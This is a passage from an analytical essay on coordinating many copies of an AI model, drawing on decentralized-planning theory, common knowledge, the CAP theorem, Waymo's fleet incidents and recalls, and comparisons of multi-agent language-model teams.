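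The theorem's proof is especially instructive about copies. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman gave a simpler version in 2000, in a conference paper with the same title. It starts from the puzzle of covering a square board with tiles, under rules about which types of tile may be neighbours. The puzzle can be enormous even when its description is short, since forty binary digits are enough to specify a board with about 10²⁴ squares. In the two-agent version, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the two answers break a rule, or if both agents saw the same square and named different tiles. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both answer from the same correctly tiled board.

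Two copies of one model get part of this automatically, because if one has the right board in its weights, so does the other. But somebody still has to find that board. The theorem's difficulty lies in this search, which is no easier when the agents are identical. The TERMES compiler did a comparable search before the robots started.

These results concern the exact optimum in the worst case, and a firm or an army can do well without an optimal policy. Finding an approximation with a guaranteed margin of error is just as hard in the worst case, but many actual problems are much easier. Nair and colleagues improved one agent's policy while holding the other's fixed, then swapped, and continued until neither policy changed. When the penalty for one kind of joint mistake was smaller, this method sometimes stopped at a pair of policies that was not the best, but restarting it from random policies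 solved that. On a 2003 desktop computer, a fast version planned six steps of the tiger problem in 1.4 seconds and seven steps in 30 seconds, so planning time still grew steeply.

Nair and colleagues say that in their model "execution is distributed but planning is centralized". The same is true of copies that a developer has trained together for a known task. Copies that meet an unforeseen task have no policy prepared in advance, so they have to work one out on the spot, and they usually have to talk to each other to do so.

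### Sharing everything or sharing little

Pynadath and Tambe (2002) added messages to the model in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. At each step, the agents observe, then send messages, then act. Sending a message may reduce the team's reward, and can increase it only by leading to better actions. They assumed that every message arrives immediately and without errors.

If messages are free, the best policy is for every agent to report everything it observes. The argument is simple. Any team that does well while keeping some observations secret could do equally well with full reports, because the agents can always ignore what they are told. Once every agent has all the observations, the team is mathematically the same as a single agent that has everybody's senses and chooses everybody's actions. The planning problem becomes correspondingly easier:

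| What the agents can observe | Free messages | No messages, or costly ones |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents' observations together reveal the state | P-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Even together, the observations leave doubt | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |

The many-copies reply therefore faces a dilemma. Copies that share everything are formally one planner, which contradicts the reply, but if they share little, they may lose the ability to act together, as the silent copies do in front of the doors.

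The first half of the dilemma is less damaging than it sounds. "One planner" describes the mathematics and doesn't require a central machine. Copies with the same weights and the same pooled observations could each compute the whole joint action and carry out their own part, provided they all compute it in the same way. The situated critique also wouldn't apply to such a planner, because the critique depends on details arriving too late or not at all, and here they all arrive at once.

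But sharing observations takes a lot of processing. In a network of a thousand copies, each would have to take in the observations of 999 others at every step. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's ratio of sites to processing capacity then applies to every copy, as if each were a headquarters. For language models, messages also use up context and computing time, and experimenters have measured this in agent teams.

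Partial sharing can avoid both halves of the dilemma, but how well it works depends on the task. At the two doors, only eleven of the thousand copies need to report what they heard. If every copy then opens the door that most of those reports favour, the group is right 99.7% of the time and earns about 19.8 out of a possible 20. This works because all the copies are listening to the same tiger. A thousand copies in a thousand warehouses would each know something different, and reports from eleven of them would miss nearly all of what the group knows.

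The warehouses may not need to know much about one another. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) studies problems in which one agent's actions affect neither the part of the world another agent works in nor what that agent observes. These problems range in difficulty from NEXP down to P. In the tiger problem, the agents are tightly linked, because either one can move the tiger for both and spoil both agents' next observations. If each copy had its own corridor, tiger and rewards, messages between them would be useless.

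Many tasks fall in between. The thousand copies that each negotiate with a supplier can haggle separately, but the value of each purchase depends on how much the others have bought. A running total of purchases would give each copy most of what it needs to know about the others. The copies lose little by keeping the details of their negotiations to themselves, as long as somebody has worked out in advance that they should share the total.

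Agents also have to decide when a message is worth sending. Pynadath and Tambe examined a system called STEAM, which Tambe had developed to coordinate teams of agents. When an agent finds that the team has achieved its goal, STEAM makes it tell the others only if

τ × *C*ₘₜ > *C*𝒸,

where τ is the probability that the others would otherwise fail to notice, *C*ₘₜ is the cost of their carrying on needlessly, and *C*𝒸 is the cost of the message. This is cheap to calculate, but Pynadath and Tambe found that in a significant range of settings it led to too many messages. They derived a more exact test, which compares the expected reward with and without the message over every possible future. The work this takes can grow as the number of states times the number of combined observations, raised to the power of the horizon. For ten steps of the tiger problem that is 8¹⁰, or about a billion. It would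 often be cheaper just to send the message.

### Never quite certain that the other side knows

Pynadath and Tambe's assumption that every message arrives is a strong one. In the coordinated-attack problem, two divisions of an army camp on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

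General A sends General B a message proposing to attack at dawn, and it arrives. But A does not know that it arrived, so B sends back a confirmation. Now B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. If A confirms receiving it, A is again unsure whether the last message arrived.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, present a proof that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some exchange were enough, and consider the shortest one. The general who sends its last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two always attack together, the other general must also attack whether or not it arrives. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

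The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one level of this knowledge. Halpern and Moses proved that when messages can fail to arrive, communication cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without any communication.

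Copies of one model have an advantage here, because designers can put the same information into all of them before they start. Halpern and Moses count this as a source of common knowledge, comparable to the meaning of a red light among licensed drivers. So every copy could know, and know that the others know, that the lower-numbered copy decides when two disagree. Synchronized clocks also make the time common knowledge, so the copies could agree in advance to act at five o'clock. But the copies can't use either method to learn what one of them saw a minute ago.

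Processors can get around this if their knowledge consists only of what is in a memory they all share, because anything one of them knows is then immediately common knowledge. A shared record doesn't achieve this for language-model copies, because they read it at different times and act on what is in their own contexts. A copy that has just written a warning can't be sure that another has read it.

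The impossibility matters less if an occasional failure is tolerable. Suppose that in the two-door problem, copy A sends its decision to copy B over a link that loses a fraction *q* of messages. A opens the door without waiting for a reply, so it never finds out whether B received the message. B opens the same door if the message arrives and otherwise listens. If the message arrives, the expected reward is +9.5. If it is lost, A opens a door alone, and the expected reward is 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. The overall expected reward is therefore 9.5 − 17*q*, which is better than continuing to listen as long as fewer than about two thirds of the messages are lost.

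Real generals could similarly settle for a protocol that, as Halpern and Moses note, makes it very likely that if one general attacks, so does the other. If each messenger has an independent 50% chance of getting through, and A sends ten and then attacks regardless, B will not hear of the plan about one time in a thousand. That is good enough for most purposes, but it is a poor basis for an action that would be disastrous if only some of the copies carried it out.

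Even when every message arrives, uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge. Suppose a message takes either no time or one second to arrive, and carries no time stamp. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver doesn't know when that second began, so it must wait longer to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of certainty takes another second, so the two never reach common knowledge. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) points out that, by this standard, nothing new that people say in a video meeting ever becomes common knowledge, because the delays on the line vary slightly.

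They think the standard definition is at fault because it requires everybody to reach common knowledge at the same instant. Their own definition refers to events instead of a shared time. When the sender sends the message, she knows that the receiver, when he receives it, will know that she knew, and so on. A note that takes a carrier pigeon seven or eight hours to deliver can then be common knowledge, if pigeons always arrive. This is enough for joint action in some versions of the attack. Suppose one general learns at noon that conditions are good and sends an emissary who is certain to arrive within two hours. If each army needs an hour to prepare, the sender can start preparing when she sends the message and the receiver when he gets it, and both will be ready by sundown without an accurate clock. The solution depends on guaranteed delivery, so it works for copies on a slow network but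 not on one that loses messages.

### Consistent answers or prompt ones

The purchasing copies' running total raises a similar problem. If the network splits in two, a copy on one side may record a large purchase that a copy on the other side cannot see. It is then unclear whether the second copy should keep buying.

Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved that no design can avoid this choice. They call a service consistent if it behaves as though there were only one copy of the data, so that anyone who reads a value after somebody has changed it gets the new value. They call it available if every request eventually receives an answer. Suppose a network loses all messages between its two halves, and somebody writes a new value in one half. If the service is available, the write must finish, and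 a later read in the other half must return an answer. Since no message has crossed, that answer can only be the old value, so the service is not consistent.

Without clocks, a computer can't tell a lost message from a slow one, so it can't guarantee both properties even when every message gets through. With timers and a known limit on delivery time, it can at least avoid giving out old data unless a message has been lost.

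In a network of AI copies, availability means that each copy acts promptly on what is in front of it. When the link fails, a copy that has to stay consistent must stop and wait, as Shakey did while it finished its calculations. If it acts anyway, it has to rely on a total that may be wrong.

Gilbert and Lynch describe a compromise in which one designated computer keeps the official value, numbers every change, and sends each one out repeatedly until all the others have confirmed it. During a failure, the others use the latest value they have. Once messages have been getting through for a set length of time, all the computers are up to date again. The designated computer is a kind of centre, but it only puts events in order and makes no decisions for the others. A network of copies could use one without becoming centrally planned.

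For purchases, however, catching up later may not be enough, because by then the copies may have signed contracts for too much stock. A safer method is to divide the limit beforehand. If the company can use 10,000 pallets, each of the thousand copies may buy ten without asking anyone, and together they can never exceed the limit, even if the network fails. But a copy that finds a bargain has to stop at ten, even when another has an allowance it doesn't need, unless they can exchange a message to transfer it.

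## A driverless fleet: one driver in thousands of cars

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the closest physical example of one AI working in thousands of local settings. Its cars run the same driving software, apart from differences between two hardware generations, but each has its own sensors and surroundings, so they are instances with shared weights and separate contexts. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November 2026.

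### What the car decides and what the centre decides

Software on board each car makes the driving decisions. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car can, for example, obey a crossing guard or avoid a swerving vehicle on its own. At 40 miles an hour a car covers about 18 metres every second, so a decision about a swerving vehicle can't wait for a reply from an office.

The centre supplies the software and maps, and sets what Waymo calls the approved scope of operation, meaning the places and conditions in which the cars may drive. Staff can limit a car's choice of routes by closing a road on the map or keeping cars off certain streets in heavy rain, and they can order the whole fleet to park. The passenger chooses the destination, so the goal of each trip comes from outside the car, as the Kilobots' picture came from outside the swarm.

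In an uncommon situation, a car can ask a remote employee for help. The employee looks at the car's camera feeds and sensor data and explains what is going on. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) sums up the arrangement in its title. According to Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, the car's software compares the advice with its own view of the scene, and can refuse it or ask for clarification while the car stays in a safe state. The local copy therefore still makes the decision, even when it has asked for help.

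Waymo's remote assistants can give its cars only limited help. Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat* quotes the newsletter Understanding AI as reporting about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, when the fleet had more than 3,000 vehicles. That is one person for more than 40 cars, so the cars must be driving without help nearly all the time. The assistants also can't drive the cars themselves. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a police officer in Austin had to get into a stopped Waymo and drive it out of the way. The officer was the one who could help in this case because he was what Hayek called the "man on the spot", while some of Waymo's assistants were 8,500 miles away in the Philippines.

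### How well the copies drive

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, or 841 fewer, which implies roughly 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse, but that figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 the company expected from human drivers.

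These are the company's own calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as the company's result. The rate for crashes of all kinds was 68% lower overall, but it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Some of this variation may come from the human drivers, who are also better in some cities than in others. But one clearly cannot tell from the fleet's average how well a copy will do in a particular place.

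The cars also benefit from preparation, since they drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). But unlike Shakey's prepared rooms, a mapped street still has cyclists, delivery vans and people who make mistakes. The second and third premises of the many-copies reply, that copies can work where the facts are and respond to what they meet there, hold up well here.

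A Waymo models its surroundings, as the race-winning Stanley did, so it is not a reactive machine in Brooks's sense. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the road-safety regulator NHTSA, mentions software that predicts what other road users intend to do. The fleet therefore amounts to several thousand local planners. This fits Müller's reading of the situated critique, in which the mistake is central control and an onboard model does no harm.

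### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Traffic lights were dark at major junctions, and police officers had to direct traffic.

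Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then they take turns. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software would also occasionally request confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time, so many requests came in together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

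A help desk that is usually large enough can fail in this way. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes one of them a minute. If the fleet sends 50 requests a minute, scattered across times and places, hardly any car has to wait. If 350 cars in one city send a request in the same minute, the last one gets its answer about five minutes later, even if the assistants ignore every other city. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block traffic, perhaps including other Waymos that then need help too. Planners who looked only at the average number of requests per car would miss this risk, because they would be assuming that cars run into trouble independently.

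The confirmation rule was reasonable for any one car, because a short wait does little harm and a mistake at a junction could kill someone. But each request also delayed the answers to all the others, which a car can't observe from its own junction. The messaging rule that Pynadath and Tambe examined assigns each message a fixed penalty, whereas in San Francisco the delay a request caused grew with the number of other cars asking. Hayek's buyers of tin would have learned of such a shortage from a higher price and used less, but the cars had no comparable signal that an assistant's attention had become scarce.

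Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or stuck cars, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings. Some of the crossings may also have followed a confirmation. They still show that the cars could generally handle the junctions, and Waymo's remedy suggests that it thought so too. It began to send every car information about regional power cuts so that the software could proceed more decisively, and none of the steps it listed was to hire more assistants.

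This remedy reverses the usual direction of Hayek's problem by sending knowledge from the centre to the car. A car at a dark signal can detect local facts, such as who is waiting and who is edging forward, but not whether one signal has failed or half the city has lost power. The centre is well placed to supply that general fact, which the car can then use to interpret the local ones without asking anyone. One broadcast to the fleet replaces many separate conversations, and each car still makes its own decision.

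Meanwhile, some cars had been blocking one another, a problem that better confidence at junctions would not have solved. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars before others. That is hard if the software and the remote assistants treat each car as independent. The jam could remain even if each car perceived its own surroundings correctly, because no single car's view shows which car should move first.

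In the end Waymo used central control. City officials were asking residents to stay off the roads, so the company paused its service, directed the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and keep training police and fire crews, more than 25,000 of whom had already learned how to deal with its cars.

### One fault in every car

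The help desk overload was a failure of something the cars shared at one moment, but they share their software all the time. Waymo reported in its recall filings that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the software defect, whereas in a recall for a mechanical defect, often only some of the vehicles have the faulty part.

The school-bus fault shows how this happens. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software made its cars stop, but it also had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of buses. The two worked together without trouble until the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a bus as obstructing it, and the car set off again while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA records 3,067 affected cars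 and 12 traffic citations, but no collisions. Brooks had the same kind of problem when sensible routines interfered with each other inside a single robot, but here the fault reached every car that received the release.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and wrote a correction, and between 5 and 17 November every affected car received it. Nobody could retrain 3,067 human drivers in 12 days. Other faults led to other kinds of correction:

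| Fault | Cars affected | Earliest reported event | What the whole fleet received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting off before a school bus had finished | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | New software, 16–29 June 2026 |
| Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Tighter limits on where and when to drive, the same day |
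| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | No freeway driving; a software remedy was still in development at the end of November |

Prohibitions reached the fleet much faster than improvements in skill. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo changed its maps and weather limits that day, and the new limits applied to all 3,791 cars (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The change was quick because nobody had to work out how a car should judge floodwater, but it also kept cars off roads they might have driven safely. The school-bus correction did not restrict the cars in this way, but the first update came more than six weeks after the first known event.

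In these cases one car's experience reached the others through people. Monitoring staff noticed an event, engineers looked for the cause, a safety committee approved a change, and the company sent it out. A mistake could recur many times during this process. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

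The clusters are unsurprising, because the cars run copies of the same software. Seven human drivers approaching a confusing row of cones will probably not all misread it, and a driver who does may notice the mistake by watching the others. Seven cars with the same software are more likely to make the same mistake, and anyone who assumes that they judge independently will then see each car's behaviour as evidence that the others are right.

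### When the correction is also wrong

By 29 June, every Waymo that could drive without a person had the new construction-zone software. But eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and Rivers reports another three on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes one case in which three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on the same day. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it.

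California's motor-vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department concluded earlier measures had not stopped the pattern of incidents, and wanted proof that the cars could reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it would let them return. The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, for the second time that year. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the other places affected. Stopping everywhere makes sense because the cars all run copies of the same driver, so one car's mistake near San Francisco is direct evidence about the cars in Miami, whereas a human driver's mistake is almost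 no evidence about a different driver.

The school-bus correction may also have fallen short. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator has opened an inquiry into whether the correction worked, because most of the violations under review came after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Shared software ensures that every car receives a correction, even if the correction is flawed because engineers misunderstood the problem.

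Waymo filed another recall in November after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. It had finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The car in the collision had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The purely reactive robots that drove into walls seem to have failed for a similar reason. A copy at the scene has the best view available, but it may still need to remember what it saw a few seconds ago.

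The June remedy for construction zones also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one. This is sensible for a single car, but it adds another kind of request for the staff who could not keep up in December. A storm or an earthquake that closed many roads at once could produce a similar rush of requests.

### Driving needs little joint strategy

Cars in the fleet usually don't need to coordinate with one another. Each takes a different passenger to a different place, and the trips add up, as chemical readings from Brooks and Flynn's gnat robots would. A Waymo needs to avoid the car ahead, but it doesn't matter much whether that car is also a Waymo. Traffic law settles most of the remaining conflicts, such as who goes first at a junction, even when the drivers are strangers who can't talk to each other. The TERMES robots needed a compiler to give them traffic rules,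 but Waymo's copies could start with rules that people developed over generations and everyone else on the road already follows.

Most driving resembles the version of the two-door problem in which each agent has its own corridor and its own tiger. The power cut created a few places where one car's move depended on another's. In those places the cars needed an order to move in, and no car could work out that order from its own surroundings.

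A taxi company does need joint strategy to decide how many cars to keep in each district, what to charge, and which city to enter next. A good choice for one district may leave another short of cars. Driving well does not settle these questions. The fleet is strong evidence that thousands of copies can act competently on local facts without a planner directing each move, but weak evidence that they could jointly run the business. To do that, they would have to divide up interdependent work and then fit the results together.

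## Coordinator, conversation or shared record: controlled comparisons of agent teams

Teams of language-model agents routinely divide up work and combine the results, and they are cheap enough to run that researchers can give the same job to the same model under several arrangements. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared a lone agent with four kinds of team. Averaged over all tasks, the teams did no better than the lone agent. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and Harvard, 2026) tested groups of up to 128 agents working through a shared record, and on one task adding agents was still improving results at 128. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because agents in the two studies read one another's work in very different ways.

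### Why the computing has to be equal

If three agents that each work for an hour beat one agent that works for an hour, the reason may be that they cooperated, or only that they used three times as much computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows the size of this problem with data from Choi and colleagues (2025), who had five agents debate their answers. Over 14 pairings of a model with a test, the debate's answer was right 71.5% of the time. That is about 4.5 points better than a single answer (67.0%), but about 3 points worse than a majority vote among the five agents' answers from before the debate (74.7%).

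The many-copies reply is prone to this confusion. It starts from the premise that copies are cheap, so it always compares a thousand copies with one planner that has a thousandth of the computing. A central planner could use the same amount of computing to think for longer, or to draft many plans and choose one. Comparing the two on equal computing shows what the arrangement itself adds. A tie would not show that a thousand copies are worth no more than one, because anybody who runs a thousand copies is deliberately buying more computing. A central planner also can't find out what is happening at the loading dock just by thinking for longer.

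Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proved that messages between agents can add information about the right answer only if the agents have seen different evidence, which is the situation the many-copies reply describes. If they all have the same evidence, an ideal reader could work out alone anything the messages contain. Discussion may still help real models, which fall short of that ideal, but then it is one of several ways to use computing.

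The copies may still need to pool everything they know. Suppose three agents each see one random digit, 0 or 1, and have to decide whether the number of ones is odd. Two agents who share their digits can still only guess, because the answer depends on the third. Agents may also fail to use the information they receive. In an experiment with one open-weight model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-choice question among the agents. After debating, they scored below random guessing and below a control run in which the messages had mismatched content. The experiment tested only one model, but it shows that a copy can receive a fact from another copy without benefiting from it.

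### Five arrangements and six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which, by a combined score on tests of general ability, was GPT-5. They used six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One model was no longer available for two of them, so the total came to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Instructions and tools stayed the same throughout. Besides the lone agent, the arrangements were:

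- *independent copies*: three agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote;
- *a coordinator*: one agent gave work to three others for up to five rounds, checked what came back and combined it;
- *decentralized*: three agents debated for three rounds, each reading what all the others wrote;
- *hybrid*: a coordinator, with some direct messages between the workers as well.

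The percentages in brackets below are changes relative to the lone agent's success rate.

| Task | Lone agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Coordinator, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent copies (+57%) |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent copies (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent copies (−11%) |
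| Computer administration | 34.4% | Independent copies, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Coordinator (−19.2%) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent copies (−14.9%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent copies (−70.0%) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. A coordinator could assign one agent to regulatory news, another to the company's official filings and a third to the effects on its operations, then combine their findings. A lone agent worked through the sources one at a time and covered fewer of them.

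The Minecraft task was to craft an object from the materials in an inventory, and each step depended on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A coordinator split the same work among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single instant lookup, and another checked the inventory, which all of them could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and by then the team had used much of its budget on messages.

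These tasks only partly test the many-copies reply. Each financial agent soon had different documents in its context, but any agent could have opened any document. The experiment is therefore about dividing up work, and provides less evidence about agents in surroundings that the others cannot reach.

The computing was also less equal than intended. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of steps and report an equal budget for reasoning. Yet the teams with a coordinator took almost four times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response) as the lone agent. They also had less than a third as many successes per *token*, the word fragment that language models read and write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the match as approximate and proposes that a team's win should count only if its opponent had at least as much computing, while a loss should count against the team if the opponent had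 no more. The Minecraft losses still count under this rule. The financial gain is less certain, because a lone agent with three times the tokens might have made up some of the difference.

### What the connections cost

The averages over all six benchmarks show what each arrangement paid for its results.

| | Lone agent | Independent copies | Decentralized | Coordinator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
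| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The error "amplification" figures estimate, from the logs of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent copies failed on 63% of tasks and a lone agent on 53%, so the copies failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, amplification did not by itself help to predict whether a team would succeed.

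The order of the arrangements still makes sense, because a coordinator examines each result before using it and debating agents challenge one another, while the independent copies' outputs went into the final answer unchecked. For instance, independent copies overlooked something already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for decentralized teams and 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. The figure of 17.2 therefore reflects the absence of any checking. A coordinator reduces it most, but debate without one also reduces it by more than half.

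Decentralized teams and teams with a coordinator cost almost the same and solved almost the same share of tasks. A large difference was unlikely with only three agents, because full decentralization needs six one-way links and a hub needs three.

Larger teams would have paid more. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns,

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

where *n* is the number of agents. Going from five agents to ten roughly triples the turns, from about 51 to about 157. Under a fixed budget, this leaves each agent too little to think with, and Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents. They tried up to nine.

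In a smaller experiment on the web-search task, Kim and colleagues combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers beat teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers, by two to five percentage points. These are small differences on 100 questions, but they fit Hayek's view that the man on the spot matters most.

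### The 45% threshold

The best-known result of the study is that extra agents stop paying once a lone agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In the fitted equation, the effect of enlarging the team is

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*,

where *P* is the lone agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

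On the software-repair benchmark, for example, GPT-5 nano, a small model, solved 5% of the tasks alone and 35% in a team with a coordinator, but Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and 50% in such a team. Each figure comes from only 20 tasks, so any of them could be off by about 20 points. Across the software-repair and administration benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases.

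The statistical support is weaker than this suggests. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that the crucial term, 0.236, is no longer significant once the calculation accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. A related term remains significant, but it indicates only that teams do better on tasks where a lone agent does better, which is not saturation. The journal version of Kim and colleagues' work, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right.

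The whole equation also fits only modestly, with an R² of 0.373, which means it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among combinations left out when fitting it. A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors add very little. The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and picks the best one for 87% of the combinations left out, compared with 20% for guessing. But it predicted that the hybrid would be best for three newer models on web search, and the hybrid was best for none of them.

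If the threshold is roughly right, better models will make small teams less worthwhile on any task that one agent could do alone. This only slightly weakens the many-copies reply, because a copy that manages its own warehouse very well still cannot see what is happening in the next one.

### A record that agents search instead of reading in full

Kim and colleagues left shared records out of their comparison because classical designs for them assume messages in a fixed format, while language models write free text. Qi and colleagues built their system, ScaleMAS, around a shared record. They took the idea from the web, which billions of people can use because nobody has to read all of it.

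Every agent runs the same program under the same instructions. No agent has a role, gives orders or sends a message to another. In addition to the ordinary tools for its task, each has three operations:

- *publish* adds a message that states what the agent did, what came out of it, briefly how, and which earlier messages it built on;
- *search* takes a description in words and returns at most *k* messages;
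- *visit* fetches particular messages by number, for an agent that wants to follow a reference.

Messages are permanent and cannot be edited. The software rejects a message that cites something nonexistent or does not explain what each cited message contributed. In the experiments, *k* was 8, and the main text of a message was limited to 256 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the task. One look at the record therefore adds about the same amount to an agent's context whether ten or a thousand agents are writing.

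The danger of reading so little is that the few messages an agent gets may be the wrong ones. Search therefore ranks messages by

score = citation weight + match with the query,

where the closest match in wording counts as 1. A new message has a citation weight of 0. Whenever a later message cites it, its weight moves 30% of the remaining way towards 1, so it goes to 0.30, then 0.51, then about 0.66. At every step of the run all weights also shrink by 2%, so a message that nobody cites any more loses half its weight in about 34 steps. Suppose one message matches a query perfectly but nobody has built on it, and another matches only 70% as well but has just had two citations. They score 1.00 and 1.21, and the message with the citations comes first. A message that doesn't match the query at all never appears, however many citations it has.

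Agents never see the weights or the authors' names, and the instructions about the record do not mention other agents. Instead, the instructions describe a long job spread over many sessions, with the record as the agent's own account of what it has already done. Each copy therefore reads the others' discoveries as its own notes from earlier sessions. This makes good use of the copies being identical, since a note written by one is likely to make sense to the rest.

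The citation weight partly serves the function Hayek assigned to prices, because agents respond to one number without knowing the reasons behind it. But it only directs attention to what other agents have found useful, and nothing in ScaleMAS would stop a thousand copies of a purchasing agent from buying too much.

### More agents, more correct answers

Qi and colleagues tested the system on web research, mathematical proofs, software repair and a new task they called Contradiction Audit. They created the audit because a lone agent already does well on many existing benchmarks, which leaves little for a group to improve. They planted 20 contradictions in the documentation of each of 16 software projects. The contradictory passages may be in different files, and each looks fine by itself.

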